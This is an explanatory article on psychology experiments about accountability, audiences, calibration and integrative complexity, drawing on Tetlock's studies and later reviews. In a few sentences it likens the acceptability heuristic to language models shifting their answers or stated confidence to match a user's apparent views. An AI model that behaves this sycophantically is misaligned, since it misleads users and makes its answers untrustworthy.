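# How accountability and an expected audience change the certainty people and language models express

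## What it means to answer to an audience, and how certainty is measured

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a belief or decision to someone else. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied it mostly in the laboratory, by asking people to judge something and telling some of them that they will have to explain their answer. This often changes the answer. Compared with people who answer anonymously, people who expect an audience may report a different level of confidence, qualify their claims more or less, and consider more or fewer sides of a question. Whether they become more careful or more stubborn depends largely on whether they know what the audience thinks, and on whether they learn that they must explain themselves before or after making up their minds. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something that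 looks similar when they adjust an answer, or the certainty they attach to it, to match what a user appears to believe.

### What counts as accountability

Psychologists most often quote the definition in a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which describes accountability as an implicit or explicit expectation that one "may be called on to justify ...". Not all researchers require justification. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on decision making under accountability, distinguishes a narrow sense, in which giving an account is essential, from a broad sense that requires only an outside party who evaluates and then rewards or punishes. A cash bonus for accurate forecasts is accountability in the broad sense, but it meets the narrow definition only if somebody may ask the forecaster to explain the number.

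The narrow sense leaves out several similar situations. A cashier who works under a camera knows that somebody may be watching, but doesn't have to prepare an explanation. A quiz contestant who wins money for each right answer has a strong incentive to be right, but earns as much from a lucky guess as from a sound argument. A messenger who passes on a colleague's findings has a listener and a motive to be clear, but no position to defend. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) make a similar distinction in *An accountability account*, a review of research on accountability at work. They say that a person must expect an evaluation and also believe that someone might require an explanation. They add that the audience must matter to the person and its verdict must have consequences, though the evaluation need never take place.

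Experiments rarely isolate the demand for reasons cleanly. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) promised one group of students complete anonymity under a code number they chose. The accountable students signed their names and expected a tape-recorded discussion with another participant, who would see their answers. A difference between such groups shows that these conditions together have an effect, but not how much of it comes from having to explain and how much from being identifiable or on tape.

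Accountability is an expectation, so it exists only if the person has noticed it. Hall and colleagues therefore speak of "felt accountability", a state of mind that formal rules may or may not produce. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports experiments with Dutch students and professional regulators in which the written instructions announced the coming evaluation. The announcement made no difference to participants' judgments, and debriefings showed that some of them had missed or ignored it. For a further sample, of judges and other legal professionals, the researchers switched to a face-to-face account before peers and professors, and the accountable participants did better on several measures. So a null result in this literature sometimes means only that the participants did not feel accountable.

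### Who asks, about what, and when

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Each of these can vary, which largely explains why studies of "accountability" disagree.

One variable is whether a person knows the audience's opinion. Someone who does can save effort by moving towards it. When the audience's views are unknown, it is safer to look for objections to one's own view before others can raise them, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism.

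Accountability also varies in what people must answer for. Under process accountability, they must justify how they reached a judgment, while under outcome accountability, their standing depends on how the judgment turned out. Outcome accountability can be hard to distinguish from payment for accuracy. Sluga notes that some experimenters ask participants to write a report defending their result, while others tell them only that they will be evaluated on how close they come to the right answer. Participants in the second group never have to give reasons, so they fall outside Lerner and Tetlock's definition of accountability.

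Timing needs the most care, because there are three points at which people can learn that they will have to justify a decision, and researchers often speak as if there were two. Sluga uses the example of a loan officer who assesses an application, decides whether to approve it, and then keeps receiving information about the borrower. If such an officer learns before opening the file that a supervisor will ask for reasons, this can affect everything, including which details get attention. If the officer learns it after reading the file but before deciding, he or she can still weigh the remembered facts differently or choose a more cautious answer, but cannot change how the file was first read. Once the officer has approved the loan, the news can affect only how he or she defends the decision and later reports having felt about its certainty.

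An experiment Tetlock published in 1983 suggests that these distinctions matter. Students acted as jurors in a murder case and read evidence for and against the suspect. Jurors in this situation tend to give too much weight to whatever they read first, a bias known as the primacy effect. According to Sluga's account, expecting to have to justify their verdict reduced this bias only in students who were told about it before they began reading the evidence. Students who were told later had just as much reason to want to look balanced, so the result points to a change in how people took in the evidence rather than a wish to sound fair. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study had just 72 participants spread over several conditions.

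Accountability is predecisional if people learn of it before forming a judgment, and post-hoc if they learn of it only afterwards. However, researchers have used "post-hoc" for different moments. In some studies, participants hear of the audience after seeing the evidence but before answering, when they may have formed an impression but haven't committed to it and can revise it freely. In others, they hear of the audience after answering, when they already have a position on record to protect.

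In the 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, some participants stated their opinions before writing down their thoughts. The researchers expected them to engage in defensive bolstering, meaning that they would gather reasons for a position they had already taken. These participants had known about the audience from the start, so their behaviour is evidence of how commitment affects people who already feel accountable, rather than of how people react when they learn about an audience only after stating their opinions.

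The evidence on people who have already committed to a course of action is also less settled than summaries tend to suggest. In a business simulation by Fox and Staw, decision makers put the most resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board. Later work by Simonson and Staw also linked accountability to further investment in failing decisions. But Sluga notes that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues more recently tried to replicate the effect and failed.

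### Confidence, hedging and complexity

Researchers have measured at least three things to find out whether an audience makes people more or less certain. Stated confidence is the certainty a person reports, usually as a percentage. Hedging is wording that weakens a claim, such as "possibly" or "I think". Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 that trained readers give a text based on how many perspectives it distinguishes and how far it connects them.

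The three measures don't all gauge the same inner doubt. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock told Julie Beck that complex speech is full of qualifiers such as "however", "although" and "but", while simpler speech piles up reinforcements such as "moreover". These qualifiers look like hedges, but they can connect competing considerations without making a claim less certain. "Interest rates will probably rise" hedges a single idea. "Interest rates will rise, although the bank would rather wait, because inflation has left it no room" combines three considerations without a hedge. One sample answer in the 1989 study, which earned a 5, weighed the standpoints of victims and criminals and still clearly favoured the death penalty, with conditions.

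The measures also give different results in practice. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, legal professionals who expected to explain themselves recalled more of the case correctly and made fewer factual errors, but they were no more likely to integrate the arguments. The measure of reasoning was crude, since it recorded whether people wrote connected prose or a list of bullet points. Still, looking only at reasoning style would have suggested that accountability had no effect.

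For a language model, researchers can also compare stated confidence with internal confidence, which they estimate from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, or from how much its answers vary when they ask the same question many times. Either kind of confidence can change while the other stays the same.

### When lower confidence is an improvement

These quantities don't show whether a person is as confident as they should be, because that also depends on how often the person is right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, when a well-calibrated person gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. A person is overconfident if their stated confidence is higher than the share of their answers that are correct, and underconfident if it is lower.

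The Brier score is a common measure of the quality of probability judgments. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each prediction and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone makes ten predictions with the same confidence in each, and seven come true.

| Confidence stated each time | Squared error when right (7 cases) | Squared error when wrong (3 cases) | Brier score |
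|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally. If a share *r* of the predictions come true and the forecaster always states *p*, the score equals *r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)². If seven out of ten predictions come true, the first term is 0.21 whatever the forecaster says. The second term depends only on the distance between stated confidence and the hit rate, so being twenty points too high worsens the score as much as being twenty points too low.

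Suppose an audience makes people less confident but no more accurate. In this example, dropping from 90% to 70% improves their score even though they know nothing new, while dropping from 70% to 50% worsens it by the same amount. A study that reports only the fall in confidence cannot distinguish the two cases. Gaining knowledge improves the score more here than adjusting confidence does. A forecaster who still says 90% every time but gets eight right scores 0.17, which is better than the score for perfect calibration with seven right.

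Besides calibration, researchers measure discrimination, or resolution, which is the ability to tell safer predictions from shakier ones. A forecaster who says 90% for the seven predictions that come true and 50% for the three that fail is somewhat overconfident, with an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 70%. The Brier score is still low, at about 0.08, because the forecaster was less confident in the predictions that failed. If an audience pushed everyone towards saying a defensible 70% for every prediction, many people's average confidence would move closer to their accuracy, but this forecaster would lose the advantage of discrimination.

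### What the reviews concluded

Lerner and Tetlock's main conclusion in 1999 was that only some forms of accountability lead people to think more self-critically, chiefly predecisional accountability to an audience whose views are unknown. As Hall and colleagues summarise the reasoning, people who do not want to look foolish, and cannot guess what would please the audience, examine their options more carefully. Tetlock told Beck, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He added further conditions for a benefit, including that people respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. In a later chapter, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) sorted the findings by whether accountability reduces a bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse.

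Thinking more because of accountability does not guarantee a better answer. Tetlock and Mellers list studies in which accountability improved the calibration of probability estimates and made people take contrary evidence more seriously. They also list studies in which it made people avoid risk or give more weight to details that had little bearing on the question. Someone anxious to overlook nothing may give weight to things that deserve none.

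Twenty years after the original review, Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) systematically searched the literature and screened more than 6,500 records. Their review in the *Journal of Behavioral Public Administration*, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, covers 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. It reports many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, as well as negative ones. To summarise each effect, the reviewers scored each experiment 1 for a positive result, −1 for a negative result and 0 for a null result, then averaged the scores, so two positive results and one null give 0.67. This average shows how consistently an effect appears, but it weights small and large experiments equally and doesn't measure the effect's size.

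The collection is also very mixed, and includes field studies of police body cameras in Arizona and corruption monitoring in Indonesia, where oversight plays a larger part than giving reasons. According to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, which draws on the review, 83% of the studies took place in a laboratory and 73% used students, who showed larger effects than professionals did. The most frequent finding was that accountable people take longer to decide, which is good evidence that they put in effort but rather indirect evidence that they are accurate.

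Tetlock says that most forms of accountability do not help, yet the later review finds many benefits, probably in part because of what researchers chose to test. Sluga observes that one large stream of experiments after 1999 used the form that Lerner and Tetlock had singled out, with early notice and an audience of unknown views, and that most of these studies favoured it. A high share of favourable results in published experiments is therefore a poor guide to the accountability people usually face at work, where they tend to know what the boss thinks.

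### Changed minds or changed reports

Tetlock and Mellers distinguish an audience's effects on what analysts *say* they think from its effects on how they actually think. A forecaster who drops from 90% to 70% in front of a supervisor may have found a flaw in the argument, or may still privately believe 90% and want protection from blame. Tetlock described to Beck "elastic-band" shifts, in which people move towards the audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone. He also said that these shifts are sometimes entirely unconscious, so asking people whether they meant to shift will not settle which kind of change occurred.

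Several observations help show whether an audience changed people's judgment or only what they reported. If a changed opinion persists after the audience is gone, the change was probably real. Improved accuracy is stronger evidence, because people cannot get more questions right just by sounding more modest. Unchanged accuracy is harder to interpret, because people may have reported the same judgment more cautiously or thought hard about a question on which hard thinking does not help. Timing also helps, since an audience that people learn of only after reading the evidence cannot have changed how they read it. Researchers can ask a language model the same question repeatedly with and without the audience, though a model's internal confidence is itself an estimate and may change along with what the model says.

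## Explaining political opinions to a liberal, a conservative or a stranger

In 1983, Tetlock published an experiment on political opinions. Kunka (1985) describes it in detail in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement*, a dissertation that borrowed its design. Tetlock asked students for their positions on three controversial social issues. Some simply answered. Others knew beforehand that they would have to justify their answers face to face to another student, who was consistently liberal, consistently conservative, or someone whose views Tetlock did not mention. Before taking a position, all the students wrote down their thoughts on each issue, and Tetlock assured them that the discussion partner would not see these notes.

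Students who expected to explain their opinions to a liberal gave more liberal answers than students who expected no audience, and those who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones. Neither group thought about the issues in a more complex way. Students who knew nothing about their partner hardly changed their answers but wrote down more complex thoughts. Tetlock also found that when students knew the partner's views, their answers moved considerably further towards those views than their notes did, which suggests that they adjusted what they were prepared to say more than what they thought.

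### The social contingency model

In a 1985 essay, Tetlock used findings like these to build a general theory, which he called the social contingency model. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the essay, he started by likening decision-makers to politicians, who want to keep the approval and respect of the people they answer to and prefer to do so with as little effort as possible. In this model, people cope with accountability in one of three ways, depending on their situation.

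People who know what their audience thinks, and have not yet taken a position, can adopt the audience's position. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic. A sycophantic language model does roughly the same with a user's opinion. Negotiators who must report back to a group that likes toughness also behave similarly. They refuse concessions and have more trouble compromising than negotiators who don't answer to such a group.

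People who don't know their audience's views can't adopt them, so they have a reason to turn to preemptive self-criticism. Once people have committed themselves to a position, adopting the audience's views and criticizing their own both become less attractive, because backing down looks like a lack of conviction. They then put most of their effort into defensive bolstering.

People can mix these strategies. Someone facing a stranger might guess the stranger's politics, shift their stated views that way and also prepare for objections. Someone facing a known liberal might be persuaded by the liberal view while trying to anticipate it, in which case their opinion would really change.

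### Eight groups of students

The 1983 experiment could not show bolstering, because everyone wrote down their thoughts before answering. In their 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues varied whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after answering. They randomly assigned 325 students to eight groups and asked them about affirmative action quotas, charging tuition at the University of California, a freeze on making and deploying new American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

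Two groups answered anonymously. Two expected to explain their opinions to a student of unknown views, two to a liberal and two to a conservative. The liberal supported affirmative action and the freeze and opposed tuition and the death penalty, while the conservative took the opposite stand on all four. Within each pair, one group wrote down its thoughts before rating the policies and the other rated them first. The ratings used three seven-point scales, from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good. The researchers averaged the ratings and scored them so that a higher number meant a more liberal opinion.

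The experimenter told students that their written thoughts were confidential and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. The experimenter also told the accountable students that their discussion partner would receive their ratings. The complexity scores therefore come from notes the partner was not supposed to see, while the attitude scores come from ratings the accountable students expected to defend in person.

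The students clearly noticed that a discussion was coming, which can't be assumed in studies of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 7, accountable students averaged 4.30 for nervousness, compared with 3.11 for anonymous students. They were also more uncomfortable with the experiment, but they liked it more (4.16 compared with 3.37) and had more fun.

### Scoring a paragraph for complexity

The sample answers on capital punishment show how readers turn a text into a score for integrative complexity.

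One student called the death penalty barbaric and argued that a civilised society does not kill to avenge a crime, however evil. This answer earned a 1 because it rests on a single consideration. Another student was torn, saying that some crimes are so disgusting that they seem to deserve execution, but that courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person. This answer earned a 3 because the student saw two considerations but did not relate them. In a third answer, the student traced the disagreement to the different standpoints of victims and criminals, allowed that leniency is sometimes right, and supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt. This answer earned a 5 because the student used the considerations to limit one another.

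A score of 7 requires explaining how several values trade off against each other, and no student earned one. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for answers in between. The score doesn't depend on which side a writer takes or whether the writer is right, so someone who gives one decisive argument and dismisses bad ones scores 1.

Two trained readers scored the texts, and their scores correlated at 0.87. Only one reader didn't know the hypotheses or which group each text came from, so the researchers used that reader's score whenever the two disagreed. They also calculated a balance index, the share of a student's thoughts that fell on the dominant side. For example, three liberal thoughts and one conservative thought give 0.75. The index correlated so strongly with complexity (−0.80) that the two measure much the same thing.

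### What the audience changed

The table gives the average complexity of the students' thoughts and the average liberalism of their ratings. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
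| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among students who wrote before rating the policies, those who expected a stranger wrote the most complex thoughts, meaning that they considered more sides of a question. They scored about half a point above the anonymous students and clearly above those who expected a liberal or a conservative. Among students who had already rated the policies, those who expected a stranger scored a quarter of a point below the anonymous students. The drop was 0.32 for those who expected a liberal and 0.17 for those who expected a conservative, though the last difference was only borderline significant.

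All eight averages lie near the bottom of the scale, so the results do not separate sophisticated thinkers from dogmatists. If every text had scored either 1 or 3, an average of 1.56 would mean that 28% of the texts recognised a second consideration, and an average of 2.05 would mean that about 53% did. The lowest average in the table, 1.32, would mean 16%. Students who expected a stranger were more likely to mention another side, but few of them can have worked out how the two sides fit together.

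The ratings shifted as the acceptability heuristic implies, but only among students who had written first. Compared with the anonymous ratings, theirs were 0.69 points more liberal when they expected a liberal and 0.43 points more conservative when they expected a conservative. Those who expected a stranger stayed within 0.12 points of the anonymous average. A low-effort way to prepare for a stranger is to tick the middle of every scale and so avoid a sharp disagreement. If all the students expecting a stranger had done this, their average would have fallen from the anonymous 4.80 towards 4, but it was 4.68. Some may still have moderated their ratings without changing the average much, since shifts to the centre by liberals and conservatives partly cancel out.

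The students' written thoughts also showed bolstering. Students who had already rated the policies listed more liberal thoughts per issue than those who had not (2.16 against 1.72), as expected if a mostly liberal group was defending its opinions. Their thoughts also matched their ratings more closely, with a correlation between liberal thoughts and liberal ratings of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for students who listed their thoughts first.

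Personality made little difference. Dogmatic students wrote somewhat simpler thoughts overall, but they bolstered their views no more than others did and criticised themselves no less. Tetlock and colleagues write that socially anxious students thought in more complex ways when their audience was a stranger, but the correlation they print is negative, which would mean the reverse. One of the two must be a mistake, so the finding is not safe to rely on.

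### What the model did not predict

Students who went straight to the rating scales gave much the same answers whoever was going to read them, even though those expecting a liberal or a conservative knew this just as well as the students who wrote first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected students to shift their answers towards a known audience's views whether or not they had time to think, because choosing an acceptable answer is supposed to be quick and almost automatic.

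The researchers concluded that students in this experiment conformed because imagining their audience's views changed what they thought about. A student who expects to talk to a liberal tries to imagine how a liberal sees the issue, thinks of liberal arguments, and forms an opinion with those arguments in mind. The thoughts students listed fit this explanation. Among students who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal listed 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 1.49 and 0.93 for those expecting a conservative. When the researchers adjusted for these counts, the shift in ratings was much smaller but did not disappear.

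The adjustment can't establish whether the arguments or the opinions came first. A student who had already decided to sound liberal might have jotted down liberal arguments to use in the conversation, and the results would look the same. The 1983 experiment points more towards a public performance, because the answers moved much further than the private notes. Kunka also cites experiments from 1976 by Cialdini and colleagues and by Hass and Mann, in which people who learned that the expected exchange was cancelled either did not shift or quickly returned to their original position. This suggests that the shifts were temporary, but not necessarily insincere, since arguments that come to mind while preparing for a conversation can fade once it is called off. Tetlock and colleagues report no second round of ratings without the audience, so it is unknown how long the students' new opinions lasted.

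Taking a position did not significantly change the complexity of anonymous students' thinking, which scored 1.56 before rating and 1.64 after. (One sentence of the paper reverses the two numbers, which does not affect the conclusion.) Only students who had taken a position and also expected to defend it thought in simpler terms. This also surprised the researchers, because work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict, had led them to expect that taking a position would simplify anybody's thinking, even in private.

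This has two obvious explanations. People who expect to meet someone may become more aware of inconsistencies in their own views and smooth them over. Or they may just be rehearsing for an argument, where having listed the other side's best points is of little use. The researchers regard the explanations as complementary, and their data cannot distinguish between them.

People may also bolster sometimes in private. Anonymous students listed 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue after rating the policies, compared with 1.75 before, and their balance index rose from 0.82 to 0.86, though Tetlock and colleagues don't report a separate test of either difference. The students seem to have added reasons for their own side while still making occasional concessions to the other, a change that a complexity score would not register.

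### What the experiment leaves open

All the accountable students knew about the discussion before they took a stand, so the "ratings first" columns are evidence about the effects of commitment, not of learning about accountability afterwards. Someone who gives an opinion believing it is confidential, and later learns that a critic wants to hear the reasons, may regret the opinion as well as defend it.

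The researchers also did not measure confidence, and they could not measure accuracy because policy opinions can't be scored as right or wrong. The evidence that accountability reduces overconfidence comes from a separate study, published by Tetlock and Kim in 1987, that used a prediction task.

More complex thinking can even lead people to worse answers when there is a right one. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, asked people to make predictions, giving some only useful information and others the same information mixed with details of no predictive value. Such details tend to make people's predictions less extreme, and they did so more among participants who expected to justify their predictions.

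The students leaned left and listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, so a conservative thought usually served to qualify a liberal argument. Qualifications raise complexity scores, so complexity rose with the number of conservative thoughts (a correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with the number of liberal ones (0.07). An audience that reminded these students of conservative arguments would have raised their scores somewhat, regardless of its other effects. This may be why students who expected a conservative had nearly the same balance index as those who expected a stranger (0.74 and 0.75), although they scored lower on complexity.

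The campus climate may also have protected liberals from having to criticise themselves. Among students who expected to explain their opinions to a liberal, the more conservative ones wrote more complex thoughts. Among those who expected a conservative, the liberals also faced disagreement, but their thoughts were no more complex than those of the rest of the group. Tetlock and colleagues attribute this to the liberal surroundings rather than to any difference in how liberals and conservatives think. If they are right, the same experiment at a conservative college should show the reverse pattern.

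### Conformity or moderation

Nobody appears to have repeated the full eight-group experiment. The closest study to a replication is Kunka's own earlier one, which follows the 1983 design. Kunka tested 135 undergraduates at Loyola University Chicago, a Jesuit university where the students were fairly conservative. He left out the audience of unknown views, so his study could not test for preemptive self-criticism. It is still relevant to the acceptability heuristic, because he fixed a weakness in Tetlock's design.

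Tetlock did not know where each student stood before hearing about the audience. A liberal who moves to the right when expecting a conservative may be conforming to the audience or retreating to safe middle ground, and the two look identical. They can be told apart only when people already agree with the audience. A liberal expecting another liberal should stay put or become more liberal if the goal is to please, but move to the right if the goal is to look moderate.

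Kunka therefore first gave the students a political questionnaire and sorted them into conservatives, moderates and liberals. They then read three moral dilemmas, about euthanasia, an escaped prisoner and a student occupation of a university building, and wrote down their thoughts anonymously. Two thirds of them expected to justify their later answers to a university instructor, whom the instructions described as either conservative or liberal.

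Conservative students averaged 18.87 without an audience on a scale from 0 to 28, where higher scores are more conservative. They averaged 12.47 when they expected a liberal instructor and 16.07 when they expected a conservative one. Liberal students averaged 8.53 without an audience, 12.13 when they expected a conservative instructor and 11.13 when they expected a liberal one. Both groups moved towards the middle even when the instructor shared their politics, which conformity would not explain.

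The evidence for moderation is thin. Each group had only 15 students, and of the individual comparisons only the drop from 18.87 to 12.47 was statistically significant. The main evidence is that the averages all moved in the same direction, and that conservatives, moderates and liberals no longer differed significantly once they expected an audience. Moderation also fits poorly with the 1989 experiment, where the scores of students who expected a liberal audience rose from 4.80 to 5.49, away from the middle of the scale. Perhaps students try to agree with a fellow student and to look balanced in front of an instructor, but neither experiment tested this.

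In Kunka's study, neither of the two known audiences made a significant difference to complexity, in line with the 1983 result. Kunka also asked the 90 accountable students whether knowing the instructor's views had changed their answers. Only 12 thought it had, and only three of those described a change in the direction their group had actually moved. Those who did shift seem to have been largely unaware of it. Some students had doubted that any discussion would take place, which probably weakened the audience's effect.

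Near the end of the session, students rated their own political position on a form that Kunka had told them would stay anonymous. Those who expected an instructor again placed themselves closer to the centre than those who did not. The instructor would never see this form, so they had nothing to gain from appearing moderate, which also suggests that they were not just managing an impression. However, the students had not yet had their discussion, and they may have described themselves as moderate to match the answers they had just given.

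People at work usually know the views of the audience they answer to. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. According to Psych Safety, Tetlock's 1985 essay recommends further study of a possible remedy, "multiple advocacy", an idea of the political scientist Alexander George. People from different parts of an organisation argue competing positions before a leader who keeps his or her own opinion hidden. The advisers are then in roughly the same position as the students who expected to explain their opinions to a stranger.

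### Two audiences at once

Many people answer to audiences that disagree. A manager, for example, may have to satisfy both a union and a board. This situation doesn't fit neatly into the model. The person knows exactly what each audience thinks but can't agree with one without offending the other, so the easy strategy of adopting the audience's view no longer works.

In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, a 2000 experiment that Aleksovska and colleagues include in their review, Green, Visser and Tetlock distinguish between evasion, which takes little effort, and the search for a complex compromise, which takes a lot. For instance, if a liberal and a conservative together ask a student about affirmative action, the student might evade the question by saying that it is a matter for the courts. Or the student might seek a compromise by proposing to give preference to applicants from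 poor families, and explain which of each person's concerns this would meet.

Both students avoid taking a side, and both might tick the middle of a scale from "unfair" to "fair". The difference shows only in their written reasons. The student who compromises connects two sets of concerns and could score 5 for complexity, while the student who evades the question may score no higher than 1. A noncommittal answer to a divided audience can therefore come from somebody who has thought hard about the question or from somebody who has avoided thinking about it.

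## Predicting strangers' test answers: learning of the audience before or after the evidence

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used a task with correct answers, which the experiments on political opinions lacked. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire, predicted the same people's answers to 16 others, and stated how confident they were. The researchers had the actual answers, so they could check every prediction.

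Some participants knew that their responses would be anonymous. Others learned, either before seeing the test-taker's answers (early notice) or only afterward (late notice), that they would have to justify their responses. Participants with early notice described the test-takers in more complex terms than the other groups did and predicted their other answers more accurately, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

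The gain in accuracy is good evidence that early notice changed the judgments themselves. It also makes the confidence result harder to interpret, because an audience can improve calibration without lowering the confidence people express. Suppose people say they are 80% sure on average and are right 60% of the time. If they then read more carefully and get 65% right, their overconfidence shrinks from 20 points to 15 even if they still say 80%.

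Complex thinking could help with this task. A test-taker might say, for example, that they enjoy big parties but prefer to work alone. A reader who notices both answers can expect the person to be sociable in some situations and reserved in others, while one who has already decided that the person is outgoing may overlook the second answer and predict outgoing answers throughout. Tetlock and Boettger, looking back on the experiment two years later, wrote that the complexity of participants' impressions statistically accounted for the gains in both accuracy and confidence. But the researchers did not control how complex anyone's thinking was, so both the complexity and the accuracy may have come from spending longer on the answers.

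### Why late notice did not help

Participants who learned of the audience late were like Sluga's loan officer, who has read the file but not yet decided. They could still change their minds, and they had as much reason to sound careful as those who were told early. Since late notice did not help them, the benefit of expecting an audience probably arises while people are reading the evidence.

Someone who expects questions from a stranger has a reason for preemptive self-criticism, so they look for answers that don't fit their impression of the test-taker. Without that reason, a person may form a quick impression and interpret the remaining answers to fit it. By the time they learn of the audience, they may remember that the test-taker seemed outgoing but not the two or three answers that suggested otherwise.

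Tetlock's 1983 murder-trial study also tested memory, and its results support this explanation. According to Tetlock and Boettger, accountability improved the mock jurors' recall of the evidence, and better recall is hard to fake. Psych Safety says early notice also made their processing less "theory-driven", meaning they were less inclined to fit the evidence to a view they already held.

Tetlock found the same pattern in a 1985 experiment on a different bias. People who read an essay tend to assume that the writer believes what it argues, even when they know that someone else chose the writer's side. Accountability weakened this tendency only when people learned of it before reading the essay. Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, notes that in all three experiments, people who learned of the audience after seeing the evidence judged much like people who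 expected no audience. However, Tetlock ran or helped to run all three, and at least the murder trial experiment was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect.

Primacy, the bias that early notice removed in the murder trial, is also less consistent than that study suggests. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports that most studies of the order of evidence within a case have found recency, in which people give too much weight to what they read last. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021) gave 407 law students a murder case, followed by evidence for and against the suspect in various orders, and found recency although they had predicted primacy. The murder-trial study does not show whether expecting to justify a verdict would help jurors who give too much weight to later evidence.

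Other research varies when people give their reasons. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a review of jury verdict procedures, describes work with mock judges. Emotion affected their verdicts much less if they had to give reasons before judging, while giving reasons afterwards did not help. The reasons given before judgment must still have come after the evidence, since mock judges can hardly explain a case they have not read. Thinking again between the evidence and the verdict therefore seems able to reduce at least some biases. Telling people about the audience after the evidence may have failed in Tetlock's experiments partly because it gave them a motive to reconsider without making them do it.

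### Why higher stakes are not the same as an audience

Early notice doesn't seem to work simply by making people care more about the task, because raising a task's importance has sometimes had the opposite effect. In a 1974 experiment by Joan Sieber, students answered multiple-choice questions about their course and stated how sure they were of each answer. Those who believed they were taking their midterm exam were more overconfident than those who believed it was practice, although the two groups scored about equally well. An exam gives students a strong motive to be right, but they don't have to explain their answers to anyone, so they have less reason to imagine what a critic might say.

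In *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (2026), participants were less confident when their choices affected a group, though no less accurate. To test whether people wrongly believed they performed worse when responsible for others, the researchers gave 108 new participants feedback on their accuracy after each choice and a summary after every ten. Confidence was higher with feedback than without, but still lower for choices that affected the group. Feeling responsible can evidently make people cautious even when they have been shown that they are doing just as well.

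### When more careful reading makes predictions worse

In their experiment on irrelevant details, Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to make predictions about two people. The students estimated the grade point average of Robert, a fellow student. The researchers told them the Berkeley average was about 3.0. The students also rated how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser. They used a scale from 1 to 11, where 6 meant no more or less likely than anyone else. Before reading anything, half the students learned that the researchers would interview them about how they had formed their impressions. The other half expected to stay anonymous.

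Some students learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 31 or 3. Others also read that he was cheerful, that his friends thought him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these added details useless for predicting grades. Other groups instead read useful facts that either agreed with the study hours (he studied a lot and found his courses extremely interesting) or conflicted with them (he studied a lot but found his courses boring). The students who judged David read similar mixtures.

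The table shows how far the average prediction lay from the middle of each scale, in either direction. A higher number means a more extreme prediction.

| What students read | Grades, anonymous | Grades, accountable | Abuse, anonymous | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Useful facts and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Useful facts that conflict | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
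| Extra useful facts that agree | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant details, such as that Robert played a little tennis and was cheerful, made even the anonymous students' predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Anonymous students told only that Robert studied 31 hours a week typically predicted a grade average of about 3.6. With the irrelevant details added, the prediction fell to about 3.3. Among accountable students it fell from about 3.6 to 3.1, so the irrelevant details cancelled most of what they had inferred from his study hours.

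Accountable students seem to have made these moderate predictions because they took everything they read more seriously, including the parts they should have ignored. When they read only useful facts, their predictions were as extreme as those of anonymous students, and when several useful facts agreed, their predictions were more extreme. Students who chose moderate answers only to avoid criticism would have stayed near the middle in both cases.

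The students' notes show how they did this. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that such a cheerful person must be superficial. A third thought that someone who occasionally played sports must have plenty of energy, and expected him to do well. When the file contained irrelevant details, accountable students averaged 2.10 for integrative complexity and anonymous students 1.50. When it contained only the study hours, students had little to reason about, and the scores were nearly equal (1.35 and 1.40).

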